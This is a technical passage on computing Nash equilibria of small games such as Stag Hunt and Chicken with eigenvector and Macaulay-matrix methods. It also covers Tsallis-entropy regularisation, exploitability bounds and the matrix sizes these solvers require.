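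To build the matrix for *x* + 3*y* we also need rules for *y*² and *xy*². The combination (1 − 3*y*)*f* − (1 − 3*x*)*g* equals 2(*x*² − *x* − *y*² + *y*), so *y*² = *x*² − *x* + *y*. Substituting this into *g* = 0 gives *xy*² the same expression as *x*²*y*. The matrix is:

| | 1 | *x* | *y* | *xy* | *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*x* + 3*y*) · 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (*x* + 3*y*) · *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
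| (*x* + 3*y*) · *y* | 0 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (*x* + 3*y*) · *xy* | 0 | −8/3 | 0 | 4 | 8/3 |
| (*x* + 3*y*) · *x*² | 0 | −8/3 | 0 | 3 | 11/3 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1, 8/3, 3 and 4. Since they all differ, each has only one eigenvector, up to scale. Dividing the eigenvector for 8/3 by its first entry gives (1, 2/3, 2/3, 4/9, 4/9), whose second and third entries are the coordinates of the mixed equilibrium.

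We can choose a suitable combination without knowing the roots in advance. For Stag Hunt, *x* + *cy* fails to separate the roots only when *c* is −1, 0, 1/2, 1 or 2. In general, each pair of distinct roots rules out at most one value of *c*. A value drawn at random from a continuous range therefore separates the roots with probability 1, although it may leave two eigenvalues very close together.

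Parkinson and colleagues find that many hand-made problems have roots that share a coordinate, and they rotate the coordinates at random before computing eigenvectors. Barrilli and Mourrain (2026), in *Eigensolvers for polynomial roots and tensor decomposition*, likewise start their solver from a random combination of the multiplication matrices. Games are especially prone to shared coordinates because the probabilities in every pure strategy are 0 or 1.

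### The Macaulay matrix

So far we have found the rules for *x*³ and *y*² by spotting useful combinations of *f* and *g*. The Macaulay matrix, which the mathematician Francis Sowerby Macaulay developed in the early 1900s, replaces this step with linear algebra. Dreesen, Batselier and De Moor (2018), in *Multidimensional Realization Theory and Polynomial System Solving*, give an example that is small enough to follow by hand:

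4*x*² − 16*x* + *y*² − 2*y* + 13 = 0

2*x* + *y* − 7 = 0.

The roots are (2, 3) and (3, 1). To find them, we first choose a degree, here 2, and multiply each equation by every monomial that keeps the product within that degree. The quadratic equation stays as it is. The linear equation yields three: itself, *x* times itself and *y* times itself. Each product becomes a row of coefficients, with a column for each monomial up to degree 2:

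| | 1 | *x* | *y* | *x*² | *xy* | *y*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadratic | 13 | −16 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| linear | −7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* · linear | 0 | −7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* · linear | 0 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The next step is to compute the null space, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. Each row is an equation that holds at the roots, so the null space contains the vector (1, *x*, *y*, *x*², *xy*, *y*²) for each root, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9) and (1, 3, 1, 9, 3, 1). The matrix has six columns and rank 4, so the null space has dimension 2, and these two vectors span it.

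But the null space contains all their combinations as well, and software may return any two that span it. Suppose it returns their sum and difference:

*s* = (2, 5, 4, 13, 9, 10)

*d* = (0, 1, −2, 5, −3, −8).

Neither *s* nor *d* corresponds to a root. Half of *s* is (1, 2.5, 2, 6.5, 4.5, 5), which has 2.5 as its entry for *x*, so its entry for *x*² should be 6.25, but it is 6.5. We have to find the combinations *as* + *bd* whose entries are the values of the monomials at a single point.

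To do this, we use the shift property. In a vector of monomials, multiplying the entries for 1 and *x* by the value of *x* gives the entries for *x* and *x*². In *as* + *bd*, the entries for 1, *x* and *x*² are 2*a*, 5*a* + *b* and 13*a* + 5*b*. We therefore need a number λ such that

5*a* + *b* = λ · 2*a*

13*a* + 5*b* = λ(5*a* + *b*).

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which has the form *Pw* = λ*Qw* with two matrices instead of *Mw* = λ*w* with one. A nonzero *w* exists only if λ² − 5λ + 6 = 0, so λ is 2 or 3, which are the *x*-coordinates of the roots.

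For λ = 2 we get *b* = −*a*, and *s* − *d* is (2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9), from which we read off *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. For λ = 3 we get *b* = *a*, and dividing *s* + *d* by its first entry gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 1 in the same way.

The result doesn't depend on which basis of the null space the software returns. If we choose the basis so that the rows for 1 and *x* form the identity matrix, *Q* drops out and *P* becomes the matrix for multiplication by *x*. Dreesen and colleagues also connect the shift step to control theory, where B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman used the same idea in 1966 to build a model of a linear system from its observed behaviour.

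### Stag Hunt and its roots at infinity

For Stag Hunt we need a higher degree. When a system has as many equations as unknowns and all its roots are finite, a sufficient degree is the sum of the equations' degrees, minus the number of unknowns, plus 1. Roots at infinity can require a higher degree, but for Stag Hunt 3 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 5 is enough. We multiply *f* and *g* by each of the six monomials up to degree 2, which gives 12 rows. There are 21 monomials in two unknowns up to degree 5, so the Macaulay matrix is 12 × 21. Its rank is 12, so its null space has dimension 9, which agrees with Bézout's count of nine roots.

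Gemp's formulas give the same degree and number of rows for this system, but the printed formula for the number of columns uses the degree of the original equations and would give only 10. This appears to be a mistake, because the rows contain monomials up to degree 5.

Five dimensions of the null space come from the finite roots. The other four come from the roots at infinity, where the parallel lines of the previous section meet. None of the 12 products contains *x*⁵ or *y*⁵, so the columns for these two monomials are all zeros. This puts two vectors in the null space, each with 1 in one of those positions and 0 everywhere else. A third vector has 1 in the position for *x*⁴ and 2/3 in the position for *x*⁴*y*, and exchanging *x* and *y* gives the fourth. All four have 0 as their first entry, so we can't divide by it to read off a root.

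The solver has to remove these vectors without knowing them in advance. Vermeersch and De Moor (2026), in *Solving Multivariate Polynomial Systems and Rectangular Multiparameter Eigenvalue Problems with MacaulayLab*, describe how their MATLAB toolbox does it. We put a basis of the null space into the columns of a matrix, with one row for each monomial, and sort the rows into blocks by degree. We then add the blocks one at a time, starting with degree 0, and record how much the rank rises. For Stag Hunt the increases are:

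| Degree of Macaulay matrix | Size | Dimension of null space | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | | |
| 4 | 6 × 15 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| 5 | 12 × 21 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 6 | 20 × 28 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

From degree 4 onward, the increases in blocks 0 to 2 stay the same and add up to five, the number of finite roots. The increases due to the roots at infinity add up to four and move up one block each time the degree of the matrix rises. At degree 5, a block where the rank doesn't rise separates the two groups. Vermeersch and De Moor call this the gap zone, and Dreesen and colleagues call the rule for finding it "mind the gap".

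The gap must be at least one block wide because the shift multiplies monomials of degree 2 by a linear polynomial such as *x* + 3*y*, which gives monomials of degree 3. The vectors for the roots at infinity must therefore be zero in the degree-3 block as well. At degree 4 they are not yet zero in that block, even though the null space already has its final dimension. This agrees with the earlier algebra, where the rule for *x*³ required multiplying *g* by *x*(1 − *x*), which gives a product of degree 5.

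Once there is a gap, we keep only the rows up to and including it. For Stag Hunt, these are the ten rows for monomials up to degree 3. They still have nine columns but only rank 5, so a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, can replace the nine columns with five that span the same space. This step, called column compression, removes the roots at infinity. What remains is a generalised eigenvalue problem with two 5 × 5 matrices:

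- *Q* contains the rows for 1, *x*, *y*, *xy* and *x*².
- *P* contains, for each of these monomials, the combination of rows that represents its product with *x* + 3*y*. For the monomial 1, this is the row for *x* plus three times the row for *y*.

The eigenvalues are again 0, 1, 8/3, 3 and 4. Applying the compressed matrix to each eigenvector gives a vector of monomials, up to scale. We divide this vector of monomials by its first entry, and the entries for *x* and *y* are then the coordinates of a root.

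Roots at infinity can outnumber finite ones. One system in the test collection for Vermeersch and De Moor's toolbox has three equations of degree 4 and 64 roots, only 16 of which are finite. Another has 120 roots, 70 of which are finite.

### How the software carries out these steps

The toolbox raises the degree one step at a time. By default, it checks for a gap only after the dimension of the null space stops changing, which avoids unnecessary rank calculations. It doesn't have to start again at each degree, because each Macaulay matrix contains the previous one. For Stag Hunt, 6 of the 12 rows at degree 5 are the rows from degree 4, with zeros in the new columns.

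For the shift, the toolbox uses a random linear polynomial first and then each unknown in turn, so a system with two unknowns leads to three eigenvalue problems. It solves the random one with a Schur decomposition, a change of coordinates that makes a matrix triangular and puts its eigenvalues on the diagonal. Applying the same change of coordinates to the matrices for *x* and *y* makes them triangular too, and each root occupies the same position on all three diagonals. In Stag Hunt the diagonals could be:

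| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 3*y* | 0 | 1 | 8/3 | 3 | 4 |
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Each column gives the coordinates of one root, so there is no need to match *x*-values to *y*-values afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues also use this ordering, but they recompute the eigenvalues of each matrix separately, which they find more precise, and match each one to the nearest value on the diagonal. Finally, Vermeersch and De Moor's toolbox substitutes each root into the original equations and reports the error.

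Barrilli and Mourrain's software can also get the multiplication matrices from a Gröbner basis, a rewritten form of the system from which a computer can derive rules like the one for *x*³ in exact arithmetic. This method suits games with rational payoffs, but Gröbner bases are numerically unstable with rounded numbers, which is one reason to use the Macaulay matrix and its null space instead. Vermeersch and De Moor also have a version that works directly with the columns of the Macaulay matrix and removes the roots at infinity without a separate compression step.

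In *Yet another eigenvalue algorithm for solving polynomial systems*, Bender and Telen (2021) focus on shrinking the Macaulay matrix, which is typically much larger than the multiplication matrices and therefore determines the running time. They choose the monomials based on the equations instead of including every monomial up to a given degree. In Stag Hunt, we can multiply *f* by 1, *x*, *y* and *xy*, and *g* by 1, *x* and *x*². The products contain no power of *x* above the third and no power of *y* above the second, so the matrix is only 7 × 12. Its null space has five dimensions, one for each finite root, and we can still shift by *x* + 3*y*. The null space doesn't include the four vectors for the roots at infinity, so we don't need to compress it.

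Some systems have roots at infinity even with well-chosen monomials. For these, Bender and Telen divide the shift polynomial by another random polynomial that isn't zero at any root. The eigenvalues are then the values of this ratio at the roots, and they stay finite at the roots at infinity.

### Gemp's assumption about shared probabilities

Gemp's exact solver computes the null space of a Macaulay matrix, sets up a generalised eigenvalue problem and divides each resulting vector by its first entry. It assumes that all roots are finite and none repeats, so it has no compression step. It also shifts by a single unknown, so it can separate the roots only if that unknown has a different value at each root. Gemp states this requirement in terms of equilibria, saying that no two may give any action the same probability.

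The three equilibria of Stag Hunt satisfy this assumption, as do the equilibria of every nondegenerate game with two actions per player. Two pure equilibria in the same row or column would require a tie between best responses, and a mixed equilibrium has no probability equal to 0 or 1.

For the Stag Hunt equations above, however, the assumption is not enough. The eigenvalue problem involves all the finite roots, including those that later fail the payoff check. The equilibrium (1, 1) and the root (1, 0), which is not an equilibrium, both have *x* = 1. A solver that shifted only by *x* could therefore return a mixture of the two and miss the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag. Gemp's solver works on different equations, which include an entropy bonus, but they too can have roots that are not equilibria. A shift by one unknown works only if those roots also differ in that unknown,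 even if they are negative or complex.

With three or more actions, the equilibria themselves can violate the assumption. Suppose two players each choose one of three actions and each receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Action 3 has probability 0 both in the equilibrium where the players choose action 1 and in the one where they choose action 2. An entropy bonus raises this probability above zero in both equilibria, but as long as both still exist, it remains the same in each because the game treats actions 1 and 2 alike.

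Gemp notes that one can drop the assumption by shifting with a more general polynomial as well as each unknown. A random linear combination of the unknowns is enough when no root repeats, and adds only one eigenvalue problem of the same size as the others.

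## What does an entropy bonus do to the equations?

With a strong enough entropy bonus, every equilibrium of the altered game is fully mixed, meaning that both players give every action positive probability. A single condition then covers all the equilibria.

In the original game, the single condition would be that all of a player's actions earn the same payoff, and in most games only the fully mixed equilibria meet it. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) express this condition through the projected gradient, the list of a player's action payoffs minus their average. They prove that a strategy with full support is a best response exactly when its projected gradient is zero.

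Pure equilibria usually fail this test. When both hunters in Stag Hunt go for the stag, a hunter's two actions have payoffs of 1.0 and 0.67, so the projected gradient is (0.165, −0.165). Putting more probability on stag would raise the hunter's payoff, but that probability is already 1. One example in the 2023 paper is a seven-player, two-action game that appears to have five equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. A measure based on the projected gradient identified four of them and missed a pure one. After Gemp and colleagues added an entropy bonus, the measure identified that one too.

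### Shannon and Tsallis bonuses

The usual bonus in game theory is Shannon entropy, −τ Σ *x*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, where τ sets its strength. Let *p*ᵢ be the payoff of action *i* against the opponent's strategy. The best response then gives action *i* a probability proportional to exp(*p*ᵢ/τ). Equilibria of the altered game are called quantal response equilibria. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced them in 1995 to model people who choose better actions more often, but not always.

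An exponential is never zero, so the Shannon bonus, however weak, gives every action positive probability. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (Tatarenko, 2025) uses the bonus for this purpose. But exponentials and logarithms are not polynomials, so the eigenvector method can't solve the resulting equations.

Gemp therefore uses a bonus based on Tsallis entropy:

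(γ/(τ + 1)) (1 − Σ *x*ᵢ^(τ+1)).

Here γ is the weight of the bonus, and τ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the exponent. A pure strategy earns no bonus, and the uniform strategy earns the most. For example, with two actions, γ = 2 and τ = 1, the uniform strategy earns a bonus of 0.5.

To find the best response, we differentiate the payoff plus the bonus with respect to each probability. The result for action *i* is

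*p*ᵢ − γ*x*ᵢ^τ,

which we can call the action's adjusted payoff. The more often a player uses an action, the lower its adjusted payoff. If one action had a higher adjusted payoff than another, moving a little probability to it would help. In a best response with full support, all the adjusted payoffs are therefore equal. The converse also holds, because the bonus is concave: any strategy with full support and equal adjusted payoffs is a best response. Concavity also guarantees that the altered game has at least one equilibrium.

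The Shannon bonus guarantees full support at every strength, but the Tsallis bonus doesn't. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) distinguish steep penalties, whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, from nonsteep ones. Players never drop an action completely under a steep penalty, but they can under a nonsteep one. Shannon entropy is steep, while the Tsallis bonus is nonsteep when its exponent is above 1, as in Gemp's case. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) uses Tsallis entropy with exponents below 1, which is steep, and Shannon entropy as the limit at 1.

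When a player has two actions, the bonus leads the player to mix only if its weight γ exceeds the difference between the two actions' payoffs. Under a pure strategy, the adjusted payoff of the action played is its payoff minus γ, while the other action's adjusted payoff equals its original payoff. For example, a hunter whose partner always takes the hare earns 0.67 from the hare and 0.01 from the stag. If γ is below 0.66, this hunter still plays only hare, and the condition of equal adjusted payoffs fails.

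### A best response in closed form

Gemp took the bonus from an earlier algorithm for approximating an equilibrium of games with billions of outcomes. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, chose the weight so that the best response has a simple formula. If every adjusted payoff is zero, then *x*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ/γ)^(1/τ). These probabilities add up to 1 when

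γ = (Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ))^τ,

and the best response is then

*x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ).

Each action's probability is proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/τ, so payoffs must be positive. At τ = 1, an action with twice the payoff of another gets twice the probability. As τ falls towards 0, nearly all the probability goes to the best action.

The weight in this formula depends on the payoffs, and so on the opponent's strategy, through fractional powers. To obtain polynomials, Gemp replaced it with a constant, the player's number of actions. Payoffs are at most 1, so the original weight never exceeds this constant, and a larger weight only moves the best response closer to uniform. The constant therefore guarantees that the best response has full support against any opponent.

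This guarantee makes the approximation less accurate. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.9, stag pays 0.901 and hare 0.67, so the true best response is always stag. The table gives the probability of hunting stag under the two versions of the bonus:

| 1/τ | Weight from the formula | Constant weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.662 |
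| 14 | 0.984 | 0.851 |

Multiplying the payoffs by a number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the equilibria of the original game, but it also affects the two versions differently. With the weight from the formula, multiplying all payoffs by the same number has no effect, but adding a constant moves the best response towards uniform. At 1/τ = 3, adding 1 to both payoffs lowers the probability of hunting stag from 0.709 to 0.596. With a constant weight, adding a constant has no effect because it raises all the adjusted payoffs equally, but shrinking the payoffs makes the bonus relatively stronger. It therefore helps to stretch the payoffs over the whole range from 0 to 1 before solving.

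Gemp also gives the closed-form response a behavioural interpretation. Quantal response probabilities arise when a player adds Gumbel noise to each payoff and picks the action with the highest result. The Tsallis probabilities arise when the player instead adds the noise to the logarithm of each payoff, which is the same as multiplying the payoff by a random factor. This equivalence holds for the weight from the formula but not for the constant weight in the polynomial system.

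### The polynomial system

Let *m* be player 1's number of actions. With the constant weight, an equilibrium requires the adjusted payoff (*Ay*)ᵢ − *mx*ᵢ^τ to be the same for every row *i*. Gemp writes this condition as *m* equations, each setting one row's adjusted payoff minus the average over all rows to zero. The left-hand sides always sum to zero, so one equation is redundant.

The equations still contain the fractional power *x*ᵢ^τ. If 1/τ is a whole number, we can remove the fractional power by taking *v*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ^τ as the unknown. The probability *x*ᵢ is then *v*ᵢ^(1/τ), a whole-number power. We also add one equation per player to make that player's probabilities sum to 1.

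In Stag Hunt with 1/τ = 3, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the cube roots of player 1's probabilities for stag and hare, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ those of player 2. Hunting stag pays player 1 0.33 more than hare if player 2 hunts stag, and 0.66 less if player 2 takes the hare. The system is:

- 0.33*w*₁³ − 0.66*w*₂³ = 2(*v*₁ − *v*₂)
- 0.33*v*₁³ − 0.66*v*₂³ = 2(*w*₁ − *w*₂)
- *v*₁³ + *v*₂³ = 1
- *w*₁³ + *w*₂³ = 1

One solution is *v*₁ = *w*₁ = 0.710 and *v*₂ = *w*₂ = 0.863. Cubing these values gives a regularised equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game with the bonus. In this equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.358. The number of regularised equilibria depends on τ and γ, and can differ from the number of equilibria in the original game.

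The only inequalities left require the *v*s to be nonnegative. We have to check the *v*s themselves, not just the probabilities, because when 1/τ is even, a negative *v* also gives a positive probability. Gemp notes that replacing each *v* with the square of a new unknown would remove this check but double the degree.

With *N* players, an action's payoff contains products of *N* − 1 probabilities, one for each opponent. Each probability is an unknown raised to the power 1/τ, so the payoff equations have degree (*N* − 1)/τ. With two players, this degree is 1/τ, which is also the degree of the equations that make the probabilities sum to 1.

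The new system has fewer inequalities to check than the earlier formulations, but usually more roots. For Stag Hunt, Bézout's theorem gives 3⁴ = 81 roots at 1/τ = 3, compared with nine for the original equations. None of the 81 is at infinity, because only the highest-degree terms matter there, and 0.33*w*₁³ − 0.66*w*₂³ = 0 and *w*₁³ + *w*₂³ = 0 hold together only if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both zero. The same is true of *v*₁ and *v*₂. The system therefore meets Gemp's assumption that all roots are finite, which the original equations did not. Most of the 81 roots are complex or have negative entries, but an eigenvector method that computes all the roots together must compute those too. A solver that looks only for real, nonnegative roots can avoid some of this work.

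A game with three players and two actions each has three payoff equations of degree 6 and three sum-to-one equations of degree 3, so Bézout's count is 6³ × 3³ = 5,832. The comparable game that Sturmfels solved without a bonus had 16 roots.

### How accurate are the solutions?

A regularised equilibrium only approximates an equilibrium of the original game. Gemp bounds how much a player with *m* actions could gain in the original game by deviating from it:

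exploitability ≤ *m*(1 − *m*^(−τ)).

If the solver's answer is not exact, the bound also includes √2 times the length of the remaining projected gradient, a term from the 2023 paper by Gemp and colleagues.

For an exact solution, adjusted payoffs are equal, so *p*ᵢ = *c* + *mx*ᵢ^τ for some constant *c*. The player's average payoff is therefore *c* + *m* Σ *x*ᵢ^(τ+1), and the best action has payoff *c* plus *m* times the largest *x*ᵢ^τ. Since no probability exceeds 1, the difference is at most *m*(1 − Σ *x*ᵢ^(τ+1)). The sum is smallest for the uniform strategy, where it equals *m*^(−τ), so the difference is at most *m*(1 − *m*^(−τ)).

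With two actions, the bound is 2(1 − 2^(−τ)). At τ = 1 this equals 1, which gives no information because no gain can exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bound is about 0.41 at 1/τ = 3 and 0.26 at 1/τ = 5, and it is below 0.1 when 1/τ is at least 14.

The bound is quite loose, because it replaces the largest *x*ᵢ^τ with 1 while also treating the strategy as uniform, and both can't be true at once. With two actions, we can find the true limit. Suppose a player uses the worse action with probability *q*. Equal adjusted payoffs mean that it pays 2((1 − *q*)^τ − *q*^τ) less than the better one. The player loses this amount with probability *q*, so the possible gain from deviating is

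2*q*((1 − *q*)^τ − *q*^τ).

The table compares the highest value of this expression with Gemp's bound. It also gives Bézout's count for two players with two actions each:

| 1/τ | Gemp's bound | Highest possible exploitability | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.094 | 625 |
| 14 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 38,416 |

The Stag Hunt solution at 1/τ = 3 has a fairly low exploitability of 0.109, but it is not close to any equilibrium of the original game. Each hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.358, compared with 0, 2/3 or 1 in the true equilibria. The bound limits how much a player can gain by deviating, but not how far the solution is from an equilibrium.

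Accuracy improves as τ falls. *Regularized Bayesian Best Response Learning in Finite Games* (Mukherjee and Roy, 2023) proves that, for large populations of players with different payoffs, the regularised equilibria approximate those of the original game as the bonus vanishes, with either Shannon or Tsallis entropy. But a smaller τ also raises the degree of the equations in the polynomial method. In two-action games, raising 1/τ from 3 to 14 cuts the highest possible exploitability to about a quarter but multiplies the number of roots by 474.

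The bound is much weaker with more actions. With ten actions, it falls below 1 only once 1/τ reaches 22, and below 0.1 only once 1/τ reaches 230. A constant weight of *m* is also larger than full support requires. Any weight above (*m* − 1)^τ is enough, even in the worst case, where one action has a payoff near 0 and all the others have a payoff of 1. With ten actions and 1/τ = 3, this threshold is about 2.1.

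### With τ = 1, two-player games become linear

At τ = 1 the unknowns are the probabilities themselves, and for two players every equation has degree 1. A standard least-squares routine can then solve the system without a Macaulay matrix or eigenvectors. Three-player games don't simplify as far, since their payoff equations still have degree 2.

The linear system has exactly one solution, whatever the game. With two actions each, let *x* and *y* be the players' probabilities for their first actions. If player 1's payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, player 1's equation is

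4*x* − 2 = (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)*y* + *b* − *d*.

The factor in front of *y* lies between −2 and 2, so when *y* changes, *x* changes by less than half as much. In the other player's equation, *y* likewise changes by less than half as much as *x*. Two lines with such slopes cross exactly once, so the equations have only one solution even when the game has three equilibria, and that solution need not be close to any of them.

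Solving the linear equations for the three classic games gives the following results, with the exploitability of uniform play for comparison:

| Game | Solution of the linear system | Exploitability | Exploitability of uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | both swerve with probability 0.526 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag with probability 0.445 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Bach–Stravinsky | player 1 chooses Bach with probability 0.529, player 2 with 0.471 | 0.055 | 0.083 |

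In Stag Hunt, the linear solution is worse than tossing a coin. Hare has a higher expected payoff against a partner who tosses a coin, so each hunter shifts towards hare. This makes stag even less attractive to the other hunter and increases how much either could gain by always hunting hare.

Gemp tested the least-squares method on random two-player games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 actions per player, using 10,000 games of each size. He drew the payoffs between 0 and 1 and rescaled them so that the lowest in each game was 0.001 and the highest was 1. He then compared the exploitability of each least-squares answer with that of uniform play. The method did better in small games, but its advantage shrank as the number of actions grew.

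The equations show why. At τ = 1 with weight *m*, the best response is

*x*ᵢ = (1 + *p*ᵢ − *p̄*)/*m*,

where *p̄* is the average payoff of the player's actions. An action that pays 0.1 more than average gets only 10% more probability than under uniform play. Substituting these probabilities into the expected payoff shows that, against the same opponent, the player earns *p̄* plus the variance of the action payoffs. Uniform play earns just *p̄*, so the variance is the whole improvement.

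In random games this variance shrinks as the number of actions grows, because each *p*ᵢ is an average over the opponent's actions, and averages over more random payoffs differ less. If the payoffs are uniformly distributed and the opponent plays close to uniformly, the expected variance is about (*m* − 1)/(12*m*²) before rescaling, which is 0.021 with two actions and 0.0075 with ten.

The worst case also gets closer to that of uniform play. It occurs when one action pays 1 and the others pay almost nothing. The exploitability is then 1 − 1/*m* for uniform play and (1 − 1/*m*)² for the linear solution:

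| Actions | Uniform play, worst case | Linear solution, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Gemp describes the method as the first least-squares approach with approximation guarantees for general two-player games. His own bound is uninformative at τ = 1, as he acknowledges in the appendix. The worst cases above do give a guarantee, but with ten actions it is barely better than the guarantee for uniform play.

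Gemp also tried weights below the number of actions. A weaker bonus lets the strategies move further from uniform, but the linear equations can then give negative probabilities. At some lower weights, the method gave better approximations and still always returned valid strategies. When he lowered the weight far enough, the share of valid answers dropped sharply. In larger games the improvement was again small. Because of these results, he used a quarter of the guaranteed weight when he applied the eigenvector method to Chicken.

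## What did the eigenvector solvers find in Chicken, Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky?

Gemp tested two solvers on the three classic games. The exact solver computes every eigenvector with a standard library, and its results serve as the reference solutions. The scanning solver tries one eigenvalue at a time and looks for its eigenvectors, using only routines that can work from random samples of a matrix's rows. In Chicken, the exact solver found three regularised equilibria at 1/τ = 3, and the scanning solver found all three in most runs. At the same setting, Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky each had only one.

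### The equations for Chicken

Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the cube roots of player 1's probabilities of swerving and going straight, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ those of player 2. With the payoff differences from earlier, 0.2473 and 0.495, and a bonus of weight 0.5, the system is:

- −0.2473*w*₁³ + 0.495*w*₂³ = 0.5(*v*₁ − *v*₂)
- −0.2473*v*₁³ + 0.495*v*₂³ = 0.5(*w*₁ − *w*₂)
- *v*₁³ + *v*₂³ = 1
- *w*₁³ + *w*₂³ = 1

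Gemp's theory does not guarantee fully mixed equilibria at this reduced weight, but in Chicken the weight happens to be just large enough because it exceeds the larger payoff difference.

### How large are the matrices?

The system has four equations of degree 3 in four unknowns, so the Macaulay matrix needs degree 4 × 3 − 4 + 1 = 9. We multiply each equation by every monomial up to degree 6. There are 210 such monomials in four unknowns, so the matrix has 4 × 210 = 840 rows. Its 715 columns correspond to the monomials up to degree 9.

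The null space has dimension 3⁴ = 81, the number of roots given by Bézout's theorem. Because no root lies at infinity, it already reaches this dimension at degree 8, by a rule that *A Stabilized Normal Form Algorithm for Generic Systems of Polynomial Equations* (Telen and Van Barel, 2017) traces to Macaulay. The ninth degree makes the shift possible.

We can also see where the 81 comes from by combining the first and last equations, which gives

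*w*₁³ = 0.667 − 0.674(*v*₁ − *v*₂).

The other three cubes have similar expressions, so we can replace any power above the second with lower ones. This leaves three possible exponents (0, 1 and 2) for each of the four unknowns, or 81 monomials. For a game this small, we could use these rules to write down the 81 × 81 multiplication matrix directly, without a Macaulay matrix.

The same formulas give the sizes for other settings. The last column is the memory needed to store every entry of the Macaulay matrix at eight bytes each.

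| Actions per player | 1/τ | Rows | Columns | Dimension of null space | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 840 | 715 | 81 | 4.8 MB |
| 2 | 5 | 7,280 | 5,985 | 625 | 350 MB |
| 2 | 14 | 493,640 | 395,010 | 38,416 | 1.6 TB |
| 3 | 3 | 48,048 | 27,132 | 729 | 10 GB |
| 3 | 5 | 1,381,380 | 736,281 | 15,625 | 8 TB |
| 5 | 3 | 131,231,100 | 44,352,165 | 59,049 | 47,000 TB |

For a fixed game, Gemp shows that the matrix's numbers of rows and columns grow like a power of 1/τ, with the total number of actions as the exponent. The growth is therefore exponential in the number of actions. With two actions per player, doubling 1/τ eventually multiplies both dimensions by about 2⁴ = 16. The computation needed for a full eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the matrix size, so it rises about 4,000-fold.

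Almost all the matrix's entries are zero. In Chicken, each row from a payoff equation has four nonzero entries and each row from a sum-to-one equation has three, so 2,940 of the 600,600 entries are nonzero.

### The exact solver

For Chicken at 1/τ = 3, the exact solver works as follows:

1. Build the 840 × 715 Macaulay matrix.
2. Compute a basis of its null space. This gives a matrix *Z* with 715 rows, one per monomial, and 81 columns.
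3. Select 81 linearly independent rows of *Z*, and the rows for the same monomials multiplied by one unknown, such as *v*₁. This gives two 81 × 81 matrices.
4. Solve the generalised eigenvalue problem for these two matrices, which yields 81 eigenvectors.
5. Multiply *Z* by each eigenvector and divide the result by its first entry. The next four entries are the values of *v*₁, *v*₂, *w*₁ and *w*₂ at a root.
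6. Keep the roots that are real and nonnegative, and cube the values to get probabilities.

Gemp computed the eigenvalues with SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing. Step 3 allows many choices of rows, some of which lead to nearly singular matrices and inaccurate roots. To address this, Telen and Van Barel use a matrix factorisation to choose monomials that are as independent as possible.

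### The scanning solver

The scanning solver starts from the same Macaulay matrix, *M*, but replaces the library's eigenvalue routine with three simpler tools.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The axes with a stretch factor of zero span the null space. Fast SVD routines usually find the largest factors, but the null space belongs to the smallest. Gemp therefore picks a number λ* above the largest eigenvalue of *M*ᵀ*M* and applies the routine to λ\**I* − *M*ᵀ*M*. Every vector in the null space of *M* now has the eigenvalue λ*, which is the largest eigenvalue of the new matrix. The number of such directions, 81 here, doesn't have to be known in advance, because the solver can compute more and more vectors, for example by doubling the number each time, until some of them lie outside the null space.

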